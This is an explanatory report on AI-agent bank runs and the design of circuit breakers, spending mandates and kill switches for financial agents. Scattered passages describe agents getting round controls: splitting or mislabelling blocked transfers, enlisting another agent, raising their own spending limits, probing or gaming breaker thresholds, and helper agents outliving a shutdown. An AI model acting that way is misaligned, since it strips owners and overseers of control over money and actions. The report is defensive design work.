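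Customers who move their deposits in search of yield create little loop gain at first, because one customer's departure doesn't make the rival bank's rate more attractive to the next customer. A rival that receives a large inflow of deposits will probably cut its rate. Money that moves to another bank stays in the banking system, though that doesn't help the bank that lost it.

If agents gradually move deposits out of a bank, the bank's losses could later lead to a run that both agents and people join. Koont and colleagues point out that regulation assumes depositors rarely move their money, so a bank can hold a bond that has fallen in value until it matures and never take the loss. If deposits leave, the bank has to sell the bond at a loss, and customers who had ignored the interest rate begin to worry about the bank. SVB followed roughly this path, with deposits shrinking through 2022 before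 the panic of March 2023.

Slok's scenario still requires far more agents than exist. *Unterschätzte Gefahr durch KI-Agenten*, on the crypto news site BTC-ECHO, counts about 69,000 active agents on x402, which lets agents make payments on their own. In *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, Crosman (2026) reports that experts see technical obstacles and customers' inertia as barriers for now. Slok's employer competes with banks for savers' money, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

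#### What would slow the money down

Accounts of Slok's essay differ on whether Muse can move deposits. BTC-ECHO writes as though it already does, but World Journal notes that Plaid, the data company that links Muse to banks, has announced only that users can view balances, transactions and other details.

Customers can get round this by giving an agent their password. Large US banks acted against that practice in October 2026, and National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) compares their terms. JPMorgan, Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab do not let outside agents log in and move money, though agents may read some account data through approved connections. Wells Fargo allows agents but treats everything they do as authorised by the customer. Schwab reported blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week by agents to move client money. IBTimes UK's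 *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* says the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses.

Blocking agents from logging in is a weak barrier over the long run. An agent with the customer's password looks like the customer to the bank's systems. Customers can also open an account elsewhere and have the new bank pull the money across by direct debit, which needs no login at the old bank. Banks may also move customers' money themselves. JPMorgan is testing a tool called Smart Cash that moves customers' funds to earn more, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026).

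| Friction | How it slows an agent | Do instant payments remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nights and weekends | Older systems close, so money waits for the next business day | Yes |
| Batch processing | Ordinary US transfers often take a day or more | Yes |
| Limits on payment size | A large balance needs many payments | Partly, as limits have risen |
| Opening an account | The new bank must check the customer's identity | No |
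| New payee or device | Waiting periods and extra checks | No |
| Blocks on outside agents | The agent can read the account but not pay from it | No |
| Inertia | People don't bother to move for a few hundred dollars | No, but agents do |

Several of these frictions have weakened recently. In April 2020 the Fed dropped a rule that limited many kinds of transfers out of US savings accounts to six a month. FedNow, the Fed's instant payment service, opened in July 2023, four months after SVB failed. In February 2025 the private RTP network raised its maximum payment from $1 million to $10 million. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to let customers send instant payments at any hour, and the money must arrive within ten seconds. Customers there can ask their bank to limit their instant payments, but the law doesn't require a limit.

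The UK has gone further towards Slok's scenario than the US. Its competition authority ordered the nine largest current-account providers to let authorised apps move money automatically between a customer's own accounts, a practice called sweeping. An agent working through such an app would need a consent with limits written into it, but not a password.

### Spending mandates for agents

A sweeping consent in the UK sets a maximum for each payment, a maximum total for a period such as a day or month, and, if the customer wants one, an expiry date. The customer's bank checks each payment against the consent. The payment schemes that technology companies launched for shopping agents in 2025 work similarly, and the consent is usually called a **mandate**.

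Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed mandates. If the customer is present, the mandate covers one basket of goods at one price. If the customer is absent, they sign conditions in advance, such as "two concert tickets, up to $300, before Friday". OpenAI and the payment company Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol gives the agent a payment token that works at one merchant, up to a set amount and before a set time. These limits make a stolen token worth little, and an agent that misunderstands its task can lose only what the mandate allows.

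These limits work only if the agent cannot change them. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that most of the models they tested could raise their own spending limits on one kind of digital wallet without human approval, according to BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?*. The bank or wallet provider has to hold the limit, and only the customer should be able to raise it. Trading firms need the same separation between a program and its pre-trade checks.

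Officials disagree about how often a person should approve an agent's actions. Barr wants explicit consent for each specific action, Infobae reports, and Bank of America wants a human to authorise money leaving an account. Breeden argues that relying on a human for every action is unlikely to be realistic, and says consent for multiple transactions is one of the main unsolved problems. Requiring a person to approve each payment would slow a run considerably, because people sleep, hesitate and miss messages, but it would also remove most of the reason for using an agent.

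Like the rate limits in the bank example, mandates do not limit total spending across agents, because nothing in these schemes adds up what different customers' agents spend. An expiry date helps only if the mandates expire before the shock.

The Agentic Risk Standard, which Lichtenberg describes, would require an agent provider to post collateral before gaining access to clients' money. This might indirectly limit the total amount the provider could handle. If the collateral had to equal 10% of that money, a provider with $50 million to pledge could handle at most $500 million at once. But a cap per provider would not limit the total across several providers.

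### Pauses in blockchain systems

Programs on a blockchain can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules, and a completed transfer is usually irreversible. Many of these programs therefore include a pause function that can stop withdrawals, and some also limit how much can leave at once. The Ronin bridge, which moves tokens between the Ethereum blockchain and one built for a video game, has been attacked both with and without a working withdrawal limit.

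On 23 March 2022, attackers used stolen keys to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million of a dollar-linked token from the bridge in two transactions. The stolen funds were worth over $600 million when the theft became public. The operator noticed six days later, when a customer could not withdraw 5,000 ether, and then paused the bridge. Nobody had been comparing the bridge's balance with what it owed, so the operator did not know to pause it sooner.

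On 6 August 2024, a faulty software update let outsiders withdraw money from the same bridge without proper approval. By then the bridge capped the size of each withdrawal, and they took about $12 million, the maximum for one transaction. The operator paused the bridge about 40 minutes after spotting the first of these withdrawals, with some $850 million still inside. The cap kept the first loss small, and the pause stopped anyone from exploiting the fault again. The outsiders appear to have been security researchers, and they returned the money. A thief might have used those 40 minutes to try again, so the case makes the safeguards look slightly better than they are.

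Stopping one bridge leaves the rest of a blockchain running, but operators can also halt the whole blockchain. In October 2022, an attacker used a bridge on BNB Chain to create two million BNB tokens, worth about $570 million, and the operators of the computers that run BNB Chain halted it for several hours. About $100 million had already reached other blockchains, where the halt had no effect. The halt trapped most of the rest, but it also froze every other user's money, including that of traders who needed to add funds to keep their positions from being closed.

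## How is a circuit breaker for AI agents built?

A breaker for AI agents can reuse three software tools that engineers wrote to protect overloaded computer services: a rate limiter, a circuit breaker and a rule for when to retry. Each takes only a few lines of code. Deciding what the code should count and where it should run is harder, because an agent that is refused may look for another way to finish its task.

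### The basic algorithms

**A token bucket** is a rate limiter that allows short bursts. With room for 100 actions and a refill of 60 a minute, it works like this:

1. The bucket starts with 100 tokens.
2. Every second, the software adds one token unless the bucket is full.
3. Each action uses up one token. When the bucket is empty, the next action has to wait.

If agents send 1,000 requests at once, 100 go through immediately and the other 900 follow at one a second, which takes 15 minutes. In any period of *t* minutes, at most 100 + 60*t* requests can go through.

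*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a single bucket for all the agents that share an access key. It also advises rejecting new tasks when the queue is full, instead of letting the queue grow unnoticed. For payments, rejecting tasks also reduces the risk of acting on outdated information. A transfer that an agent requested at 10:00 because of a false report could otherwise leave the queue at 10:14, after the bank had corrected the report. A bucket for payments should also count pounds, so that a £1 million transfer uses a thousand times as much of the allowance as a £1,000 one.

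A software circuit breaker usually has three states, named after electrical wiring, where current flows through a closed circuit and stops when the circuit opens. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) built a circuit breaker in *HiveMind* for programming agents that share access to a language model.

| State | What happens to requests | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | All requests pass, and the software counts failures | The breaker opens if at least half of the last 20 requests failed |
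| Open | The software refuses every request at once | After ten seconds, the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | One test request passes | If it succeeds the breaker closes, and if it fails the breaker opens again |

This design suits a service that is failing. In a bank run, every transfer succeeds until the bank runs short of cash, so a breaker that counts failures would stay closed until then and let the withdrawals through. A breaker for payments has to measure how much money agents are trying to move. The half-open test needs to change too, because one successful payment shows that the payment system works but not that the agents have stopped trying to withdraw their money.

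**Randomised retry** decides when a program that met a refusal should try again. Counting retries from *k* = 0, Agyemang and colleagues use this rule, up to a maximum wait:

wait = base × 2^*k* + a random amount between zero and base

With a base of one second, the waits are 1–2 seconds, then 2–3, 4–5 and 8–9. The doubling gives the service time to recover, and the random extra of up to a second spreads out the callers. Without it, a thousand agents refused at 10:00:00 would all retry at 10:00:01, 10:00:03 and 10:00:07, and each burst could trip the breaker again.

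Agyemang and colleagues built their software after starting 11 programming agents at once in April 2026. Three of the agents failed, although the service could have handled all 11 one after another. The researchers estimate that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented the failures.

Two details of their rule would cause trouble in a larger fleet. First, the random part of the wait never exceeds one second in this example, so a thousand agents refused together would still return within a second of each other. Drawing the whole wait at random, perhaps from anywhere in the next half hour, would spread out their returns much more. Second, if the service announces a waiting time, that time replaces the calculated one. If a bank told every agent to come back in 30 minutes, they would all return together again.

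Agyemang and colleagues also want every request to get through eventually, which makes sense for programming work. But in the bank example, well-behaved retries alone would still move the whole £5 billion to other banks, only in a more orderly way.

### What changes when the caller is an agent

When a request is blocked, a conventional program repeats it or stops, but an agent can try another approach. Suppose a treasury agent is instructed to protect its company's cash, and the transfer tool blocks a £1 million transfer to a new bank. The agent might split the transfer into smaller ones, like the trading agent that splits a blocked order. It could instead describe the transfer as a supplier payment, or have the new bank collect the money by direct debit.

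It could also ask another agent to make the transfer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for the Australian government, calls this a "confused deputy" failure. An agent without permission asks one that has it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. The report recommends narrowing permissions at every hand-off and checking authority again at each sensitive action.

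One of their examples shows why a single check at the start is not enough. A company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only when the negotiation began, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

A limit has to apply to the effect, which here is money leaving the account. If it applies to a particular tool or type of payment, the agent can use another tool or label the payment differently. The bank account is a good place for the check because every payment route passes through it. The counting software should read the amount from the payment order, because the agent's own description may be wrong. Wang and Saxena similarly advise that loss limits in trading use the broker's data instead of prices that the language model has extracted from text.

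As with trading firms' checks, the limit also has to run outside the model, because the model may misapply a written rule or follow a contrary instruction an attacker has hidden in an e-mail. In a safer design, the agent can only propose a payment. A separate program holds the bank credentials, checks the proposal against the limits, and pays or refuses. The agent cannot skip this program because it has no bank credentials.

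Speed is another reason to keep the model out of the decision to stop. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several language-model agents debate each trade. Even its fastest configuration took more than four minutes to reach a decision. If the treasury agents took that long to agree to a stop, £4 billion could leave the bank in the meantime.

### Keeping count across a fleet

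A limit on a whole fleet of agents needs one shared count, and simple code can get that count wrong. If £1 million remains in the fleet's allowance and two agents check it at the same instant, each will find £1 million available and send it, taking the fleet £1 million over its limit.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested this fault with agents that shared a budget for language-model use. The agents overspent in all 30 runs when they drew on the budget at once without coordination, and in none when the software locked the count so that only one agent at a time could change it. Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents exceeding their budgets. These come from public bug reports, so they show that the problem recurs in different products but not how common it is.

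The reliable method is to reserve the money before spending it:

1. The software locks the count.
2. It subtracts the amount of the proposed payment, or refuses if too little remains.
3. It unlocks the count and sends the payment.
4. If the payment fails, it adds the amount back.

Khan's default method had to reserve four to six times the eventual cost, because nobody knows in advance how long a model's answer will be. Reserving the right amount is easier with payments, because their amounts are fixed. For a share purchase, the software could reserve the cost at the highest price the agent is allowed to pay.

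**Actions already under way** may continue after the breaker trips. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) describes a cost breaker for agents that stops later calls but cannot undo the spending that tripped it. If £1 billion is leaving a bank every minute, nearly £17 million leaves in each second between crossing the threshold and stopping the payments. Counting money when an agent requests it, before it leaves, shortens that delay.

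Tasks, like payments, can still be in progress when someone stops an agent. The agent may have started helper agents that keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown message down to every helper and giving each helper an expiry time in case the message does not arrive.

**Saved state** prevents a restart from cancelling a stop. If the breaker keeps its count only in working memory, a crash or routine software update resets it, and the agents can start sending again. The record should therefore be kept in permanent storage that the agents cannot edit. It also matters whose activity each record covers. *Cooldown Landmines* (2026) describes shared access points to language models where one customer can cause a cooldown that affects another, unless the software separates their records.

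**A safe fallback** is what the system does while the agents are stopped. The treasury fleet's fallback could be to leave balances where they are and let people send urgent payments. Wang and Saxena recommend that a trading agent stop trading when it reaches its loss limit instead of selling its position, because in their simulation the forced sales pushed other agents over their own limits. Stopping can cause harm when agents quote prices, as the bond dealers' agents do in the earlier example.

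The fallback also has to work when it is unclear what has already happened. If the connection drops during a payment, an agent that tries again may pay twice. A unique reference on each payment lets the bank recognise the repeat. If that isn't possible, the safe choice is to wait for a person to check. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes financial transactions as irreversible and argues that irreversible actions need the most reliable real-time controls.

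### One event in the treasury fleet

Suppose the companies in the opening example all rent their thousand treasury agents from one vendor, whose software counts requests to move money out of each bank. On an ordinary morning, the agents request transfers of about £5 million a minute. The thresholds below are invented, and each control takes two seconds to start working.

| Time | Stage | What happens | Total gone |
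|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | False report | Agents begin requesting transfers of £1 million, about 17 a second | £0 |
| 10:00:03 | Alarm | Requests reach £50 million, and the software alerts staff | £50 million |
| 10:00:06 | Throttle trips | Requests reach £100 million. Two seconds later, a token bucket cuts the flow to £1 million a second | £133 million by 10:00:08 |
| 10:00:12 | Stop trips | Requests reach £200 million. Two seconds later, the software refuses all transfers out of the bank | £139 million by 10:00:14 |
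| 10:00–10:30 | Human review | Staff look for the cause. Payroll goes out at 10:10 | £139 million, plus payroll |
| 10:30 | Test flow | A sample of agents runs with payments switched off, then with real money | Little change |
| 10:40–11:10 | Full restart | The vendor reconnects the other agents in random groups | Ordinary payments resume |

**Alarm, throttle and stop.** The breaker must count requested transfers rather than completed ones to decide when to stop the agents. The throttle limits completed transfers to £1 million a second, or £60 million a minute, so they would never reach the £200 million a minute that triggers the stop, and the agents would keep draining the bank. The software must also count each agent's request only once, even if the agent retries it, or a few agents that retry quickly could look like a panic.

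With the stop alone, £233 million would have left by 10:00:14, so the throttle keeps another £94 million in the bank. The throttle also lets a smaller burst through without a stop. If 150 companies each had a £1 million tax payment due at 10:00 and their agents sent requests at the same rate, the throttle would delay the last 17 payments by less than 20 seconds, and requests would never reach the £200 million threshold.

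In the opening example, a freeze could block the payroll due at ten past ten. The vendor can prevent this with a list of exempt payments whose recipients and amounts staff approved beforehand. The list has to be outside the agents' control, because an agent trying to move money out of the bank might otherwise mark the transfer as payroll.

**Human review.** If staff spent one minute on each of the thousand agents' requests, they would need almost 17 hours. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for reviewers and slowing or pausing agents when requests exceed it. In this case, staff would work faster by looking for a common cause. They could read the records of ten agents, find the same news item in all of them, and call the bank to check it.

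Staff should also check whether any agents acted on a message from another agent, because an agent that an attacker has tampered with needs to stay disconnected. Before the restart, they correct the news feed and delete the refused requests. Otherwise the old transfers might go out as soon as the breaker closes.

**Test flow.** At 10:30, the vendor picks 50 agents at random and runs them with payments switched off. If 40 still try to move their money, the cause is still present. If none do, the vendor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the fleet would. Even at 6%, 60 agents would request £60 million in the first wave, and the throttle could spread those requests over a minute.

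One weakness of the trial is that no money moves, so the agents can't react to each other's withdrawals. The vendor next lets the same 50 agents make real payments for ten minutes and watches the bank's total outflow.

Two people approve a full restart, and the vendor then reconnects the agents in random groups over half an hour. The breaker should use a much lower threshold for letting agents back than for stopping them. For example, it could stop the fleet at £200 million of requests a minute but allow the next group back only while requests stay below £20 million a minute. With one threshold for both, the breaker could switch on and off repeatedly as requests hovered around £200 million. Wang and Saxena recommend this kind of gap, which engineers call hysteresis, for trading agents.

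If the report were true, the test would show most agents still trying to leave, and a longer stop would not change that. The vendor would then have to ask whether it had any right to keep its customers' money in a failing bank.

### Proposals for large populations of agents

The vendor in this example can see and stop every agent. Two recent proposals consider groups of agents with many different owners. Neither proposal is in force or specifies thresholds.

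In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a controlled "sandbox" economy in which AI agents would trade with each other. The proposal is meant for a much larger network of agents than exists today. Its circuit breaker would watch for volatility, a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast.

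The breaker would respond in tiers. It would start locally, by raising transaction costs or limiting transaction rates for particular agents or one part of the market. The top tier would pause all non-essential agent activity across the system. Full operation could resume only after the problem had been analysed, classified and, if necessary, contained. This requirement fits Nagaraj and Lee's finding that one cannot tell from the total alone whether agents are reacting to news, copying each other or spreading an attack.

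How well higher transaction costs work would depend on why agents are moving money. A 1% fee on a £1 million transfer, or £10,000, might deter an agent seeking a slightly better interest rate, but an agent that expects to lose the whole £1 million would pay it. A pause on "non-essential" activity requires someone to define in advance what is essential, as the vendor did with payroll.

Tomašev and colleagues also want authorised overseers to be able to interrupt any agent and all the work it has handed to other agents, and to resume that work safely if the interruption proves unnecessary. This would be easier in a sandbox, where the operator could track every task, than in today's financial system, where those other agents may run on another company's computers.

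Reid and colleagues describe a less futuristic case, in which many households use agents to shop for energy. When one supplier cuts its price slightly, the agents all switch to it. The supplier then raises its price in response to the extra demand, and the agents all leave for the next-cheapest supplier. To damp such swings, they propose mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. They also propose monitoring the whole population of agents for actions that coincide, with tiered breakers that limit or pause activity.

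A delay of equal length for everyone would postpone the transactions without spreading them out. With a five-minute delay, the £1 billion of transfers that agents request in the minute after 10:00 would all leave in the minute after 10:05. The delay helps if someone monitors the waiting transfers and acts before they leave. At 10:01 the monitor could show £1 billion waiting. Staff would then have four minutes to check the report, and the companies could cancel their transfers without having to ask for money back. Reid and colleagues separately suggest a "clearance period" for transactions between organisations, which would give people this chance to intervene.

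The delay would also hold up urgent payments, and it works only where agents cannot choose a faster route. The report therefore assigns both controls to the operator of shared infrastructure, not to each company.

Reid and colleagues also recommend hiding a breaker's trigger from the agents so that they cannot game it. Their recommendation is for breakers that protect shared resources, but hiding the trigger could also weaken the magnet effect in a run. However, a threshold is hard to hide from agents that can test it by sending requests of different sizes and recording which ones the breaker refuses.

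### What existing guidance and code contain

Cloud providers already publish advice on stopping a misbehaving agent. One detailed example is AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business. It tells companies to learn each agent's normal behaviour and to respond automatically when the agent departs too far from it, in this order:

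1. Save a copy of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. Revoke its credentials.
3. Alert the systems that depend on it, so that they switch to a safe fallback.

AWS warns against stopping the agent's program without revoking its credentials, because someone could restart it with the same permissions. It also recommends requiring more than one person to authorise a restart and testing the whole procedure every three months.

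Most of this would work for the treasury fleet, but the timing would not. AWS aims to isolate an agent within minutes, and £1 billion could leave the bank in the first minute. A payment system should block transfers first and save the evidence afterwards. The detection method is also applied to each agent separately, so it could miss a thousand transfers that are each normal for its company. AWS covers coordination among agents in a separate part of its guidance.

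Kova Wallet's *Circuit Breaker* documents working code for agents that spend cryptocurrency. By default, the breaker trips after the wallet has refused five transactions in a row for breaking the owner's rules, such as a spending limit. It then blocks every transaction for five minutes. The code stores the count of refusals and the cooldown's end time, and it has no reset command that an agent could use.

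The breaker has only two states. When the cooldown ends, it closes fully without a test transaction. A single permitted transaction resets the count of refusals to zero, so an agent could make four forbidden attempts, send one tiny permitted payment, and start again. The wallet would still refuse each forbidden transaction, but the breaker would never trip. The agent can also look up the threshold and check whether the breaker is open, which is the opposite of what Reid and colleagues recommend.

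The documentation warns that if several agents share a breaker, one of them could deliberately trigger five refusals and lock out the rest. Developers can avoid this by giving each agent its own identity and refusal count. Separate counts make sense for catching a faulty agent, but they leave no count for the fleet as a whole. The treasury agents would not trip this breaker, because their owners' rules allow every transfer they make.

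Kova Wallet has a stricter rule for its audit log. If the software fails to write to the log three times in a row, it blocks all transactions until someone resets it. Developers cannot switch this rule off. The rule is closer to a kill switch than to a circuit breaker, and it prevents agents from continuing to spend without a record of what they did.

#### The audit of published trading agents

Controls that run outside the model seem to be rare in published academic designs for AI trading agents. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 of these designs and found no paper that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. They then examined the code of the seven designs with public code and found no stop-loss, position cap or limit on total losses that ran outside the model.

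Some systems offered less protection than their code or papers suggested. In TradingAgents, the model filled in a stop-loss field in its report, but nothing enforced the number. FinAgent's code contained a stop-loss strategy that the program never used. The QuantAgent paper described a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss, but the released code had neither.

All seven are research prototypes, and none contains code that sends an order to a broker, so the results don't show that agents with real money lack such limits. Wang and Saxena relied on a language model for much of the code review, and it gave the same rating in three separate runs 89% of the time. They used a conventional search of the code to check for order-sending and risk limits.

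The gap still matters because people build on this code. By October 2026, TradingAgents had more than 100,000 stars, a measure of popularity, on the code-sharing site GitHub. A user who connects it to a brokerage account has to add the missing limits. In the US, the broker's pre-trade controls would still apply, but they might not stop an agent from selling all its owner's holdings after reading a false headline.

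## Which parameters decide whether a breaker works?

The treasury fleet's breaker stopped all transfers at £200 million a minute, a figure chosen to suit the example. The operator of a real breaker would have to choose that threshold and eight other settings: what the breaker measures, over what period, what it stops, how fast the stop takes effect, how long it lasts, how activity restarts, which payments are exempt and who may overrule it. Most of these can be set too tight, so that the breaker holds up payrolls and staff learn to switch it off, or too loose, so that it trips after the money has gone.

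### The trigger quantity

In a bank run, agents read a report, exchange messages, request transfers and finally send money, and a breaker can measure activity at any of these stages. A breaker that measures the bank's remaining cash reacts after the loss. One that measures messages between agents reacts early but trips often, because agents can discuss a bank at length without moving any money. Measuring requested transfers is a reasonable compromise, because requests come after the discussion but before the money leaves.

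The operator must also choose whether the breaker measures gross or net outflows. If £300 million leaves a bank in a busy minute and £290 million arrives, a gross trigger of £200 million stops harmless business. A net trigger of the same size would not fire, but it could miss the start of a run while payments that customers arranged earlier are still arriving and offset the withdrawals.

Neither total shows whether the agents are acting alike. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) defines a measure of this that a breaker could use, the average similarity of agents' realised actions. "Realised" excludes decisions that an approval rule or limit blocked. Similarity is a poor trigger by itself, because three agents that each pay an electricity bill at midnight would score very highly. It is more useful as a second condition, so that the breaker trips only when the total is large and most of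 the money is going the same way.

A trading breaker could measure liquidity, meaning how easily the market can absorb an order. *Optimal execution and speculation with trade signals* (2023) models a halt that begins when an order would push liquidity below a set level, and treats Nasdaq's price bands as a more practical substitute. A liquidity trigger could detect the bond dealers' agents withdrawing their quotes, which a count of sales would miss. But a halt would not bring the quotes back, so this trigger might need to call in human dealers instead.

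### The threshold, and how often it trips by mistake

Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 5% chance of making a payment each minute, so that 50 pay on average. If they decide independently, the standard deviation (how far the count typically differs from its average) is the square root of 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 6.9. An operator might set the threshold at 78, about four standard deviations above the average. The count would reach 78 in roughly one minute in 10,000, or about once a week if the agents run day and night.

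Now suppose that any two agents' decisions have a correlation of 0.1. When one agent pays, the chance that another pays in the same minute rises from 5% to 14.5%. That may sound modest, but 1,000 agents form almost 500,000 pairs, and the overlaps add up:

variance of the count = *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ]

Here *N* is the number of agents, *p* is each agent's chance of paying and ρ is the correlation. The term in square brackets equals 100.9, so the variance is about a hundred times larger than for independent agents, and the standard deviation is 69, about ten times larger. Kohli uses the same relationship to infer the effective number of independent decision-makers from total trading. By that measure, these thousand agents are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

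How often a threshold of 78 would then trip depends on how the agents bunch together. The usual bell curve can't answer this, because with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 69 it would put almost a quarter of minutes below zero payments. Two other patterns fit the same average and the same correlation:

- **Constant drift.** The agents' shared tendency to pay varies from minute to minute (here, following a beta distribution). The count reaches 78 in about 22% of minutes, or more than 300 times a day.
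- **Rare bursts.** In most minutes 4% of the agents pay, but about once every 49 minutes just over half of them pay together. The count reaches 78 in about 2% of minutes, or 30 times a day.

If all this activity is harmless, all of those trips are false. An operator who assumed independence would have expected one a week.

With constant drift, the threshold would have to rise to about 590 to bring trips back to about one a week. At that threshold, a real panic that moved 500 agents in a minute would not trip the breaker.

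The operator therefore needs minute-by-minute records of the agents' combined activity, including on paydays, tax deadlines and days of bad news. Testing one agent at a time can't measure the correlation between them. Ross and colleagues estimate one kind of correlation between models. They fit a formula that predicts each model's trades from the market data it saw, then, on fresh scenarios, compare the parts of the models' trades that the formulas don't explain. This isolates shared behaviour beyond the models' ordinary response to the market. The operator needs the full correlation to set a threshold, because a tax deadline that sensibly prompts every agent to pay raises the count as much as a shared mistake does.

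Some bunching is predictable, such as at 9:00 a.m. on payday. A higher threshold at that time would avoid many false trips, but an attacker could time an attack to take advantage of it.

Thresholds also go out of date. If the fleet grows to 2,000 agents that each make payments at the same rate as before, the average rises to 100 payments a minute, and a threshold of 78 would trip the breaker constantly even if the agents acted independently.

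In Kohli's simulated market, tighter breaker settings reduced the worst agent-driven falls more but restricted trading more often. The breaker tripped when the agents' combined trading reached a set share of a normal day's volume, then capped their trading at half that share. A 10% threshold reduced the worst falls by 59% but restricted trading on 54.4% of days, which is closer to a permanent limit than to an emergency control. A 20% threshold reduced the falls by 35% and restricted trading on 14.6% of days, while a 30% threshold reduced them by 27% and restricted trading on 10.2% of days. Raising the threshold from 10% to 20% thus removed almost three-quarters of the restricted days and kept more than half of the reduction in the worst falls.

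Measurement errors can cause false trips too. To protect clients' privacy, Kohli added random noise to the total the breaker used. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise tripped the breaker on an extra 23.4% of days. With ten million clients it caused no extra trips, because the noise was tiny compared with the total.

### The measuring window

A short window catches sudden bursts, while a long one catches smaller rises that last. In the earlier example, the independent agents make an average of 50 payments a minute, and the one-minute threshold of 78 is 56% above normal. Over ten minutes, the average is 500 and the standard deviation is about 22, so an equally cautious threshold is 588, only 18% above normal.

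If payments rise to 65 a minute and stay there, the ten-minute count reaches its threshold after about six minutes. The one-minute count would reach its threshold of 78 in only about one of every twenty minutes. If payments jump to 200 a minute, the one-minute count trips after 11 seconds and the ten-minute count after 35 seconds.

A long window is less useful if the agents stay correlated for longer than the window. Averaging over ten minutes cancels random ups and downs, but not the effect of a rumour that all the agents follow for half an hour. A long window also keeps the count high after a burst has ended, which could delay a restart.

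An operator can use two time windows at once. Draft EU standards that ESMA prepared in 2025 would require exchanges to compare prices with both a static and a dynamic reference price, unless an exchange could show that one was enough. A breaker for agents could similarly have one limit per minute and another per day. An agent that learned the one-minute limit and stayed just below it would eventually reach the daily limit.

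The window should also roll forward continuously. If the count resets on the minute, 140 payments between 10:00:30 and 10:01:30 could be split into 70 in each minute, and neither count would reach the threshold of 78.

### Scope

A breaker's scope covers what it counts and what it stops, and the two can differ. Suppose the thousand agents hold accounts at five banks, 200 at each, and a faulty update raises their payments by 60%. The fleet's total rises from 50 to 80 a minute, enough to trip a threshold of 78. Each bank's total rises from 10 to 16. If a bank also set its threshold four standard deviations above normal, at about 22, its breaker would not trip.

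This is a reason to count actions across many agents but stop only some of them. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a limit on each customer-facing agent's total actions as well as on each single action. It also proposes monitoring the total across agents that use the same vendor's model, since one update could change them all. If that total trips the breaker, the operator could stop only the agents on the new version. This requires labeling each payment with the agent and model that produced it.

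If the stop is too narrow, activity moves elsewhere. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA publishes supervisory briefing on the calibration of circuit breakers* (2023) reports that European venues used significantly different settings even for the same financial instruments. An agent stopped at one venue could send its order to another. A stop that is too wide harms people who had no part in the problem. Freezing five banks because customers were fleeing one could also make depositors suspect the other four.

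### The delay before the stop

As an illustration, suppose 1,000 agents each make two transfers of £500 a minute because of a fault. They move £1 million a minute, and if the stop takes effect after 90 seconds, £1.5 million has gone:

loss = agents × transfers per minute × amount × minutes of delay = 1,000 × 2 × £500 × 1.5

The 90 seconds might consist of 60 seconds before the software updates its count, 20 for a person to confirm the alarm and 10 for the stop to reach every agent. Removing the person's confirmation would save about £333,000, while updating the count every second could save almost £1 million and still leave the decision to a person.

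The formula assumes a steady rate, but the rate grows in a cascade, so a faster breaker helps most when the agents are reacting to each other. If the rate starts at £1 million a minute and doubles every 30 seconds, about £5 million leaves in 90 seconds. Halving the delay to 45 seconds cuts the loss to about £1.3 million, a reduction of almost three-quarters, whereas at a steady rate it would only halve the loss.

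ESMA's draft would require exchanges to issue real-time alerts within five seconds, as trading firms already must. Even before anyone reads the alert, a five-second delay costs about £83,000 for this fleet and £83 million in the opening bank run, at £1 billion a minute.

A breaker can also stop activity too soon. If it acts on a single reading, it will trip when a data feed sends a wrong number. The 15-second wait in the US price bands guards against this. For irreversible payments, it might be better to slow them immediately and wait for a second reading before stopping them.

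### The length of the pause

The right length for a halt depends on whether the cause goes away by itself. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates a market in which faulty orders arrive for a fixed period. Its circuit breaker stops all orders for a set time while the faulty period keeps running, so a long enough halt can outlast the fault. This may be realistic for a burst of mistaken orders, but an AI agent with an unfinished task can wait for the halt to end and then continue.

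A pause of a few seconds may be enough to stop selling triggered by falling prices, but a pause in response to a false report has to last until people correct the report. If an attacker controls an agent, pausing it won't solve the problem, however long the pause lasts.

The operator usually doesn't know the cause when the breaker trips. One solution is a short automatic minimum pause that staff can extend in steps, up to a published maximum. Without a maximum, the breaker becomes a kill switch. If a pause lasts too long, suppliers go unpaid, traders can't meet demands for cash, and agents have more time to find a route that the breaker doesn't cover.

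*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) gives the rules for a group of agents that trade crypto tokens with real money. An agent must wait about 20 minutes between two sales of the same token, and about 40 minutes before it buys back a token it has sold. These cooldowns on individual agents discourage pointless trading back and forth, but they do not delay an agent's first sale, so a thousand such agents could all sell in the same minute however long the cooldown was.

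### Restart

Payments that come due during a pause still need to be made afterwards. Suppose the breaker stops the 1,000 agents for 30 minutes, and together they normally make 50 payments a minute. By the end, 1,500 payments are waiting. If the breaker then lets all payments through at once, the backlog goes out with the next minute's 50, and the total of 1,550 trips the breaker again.

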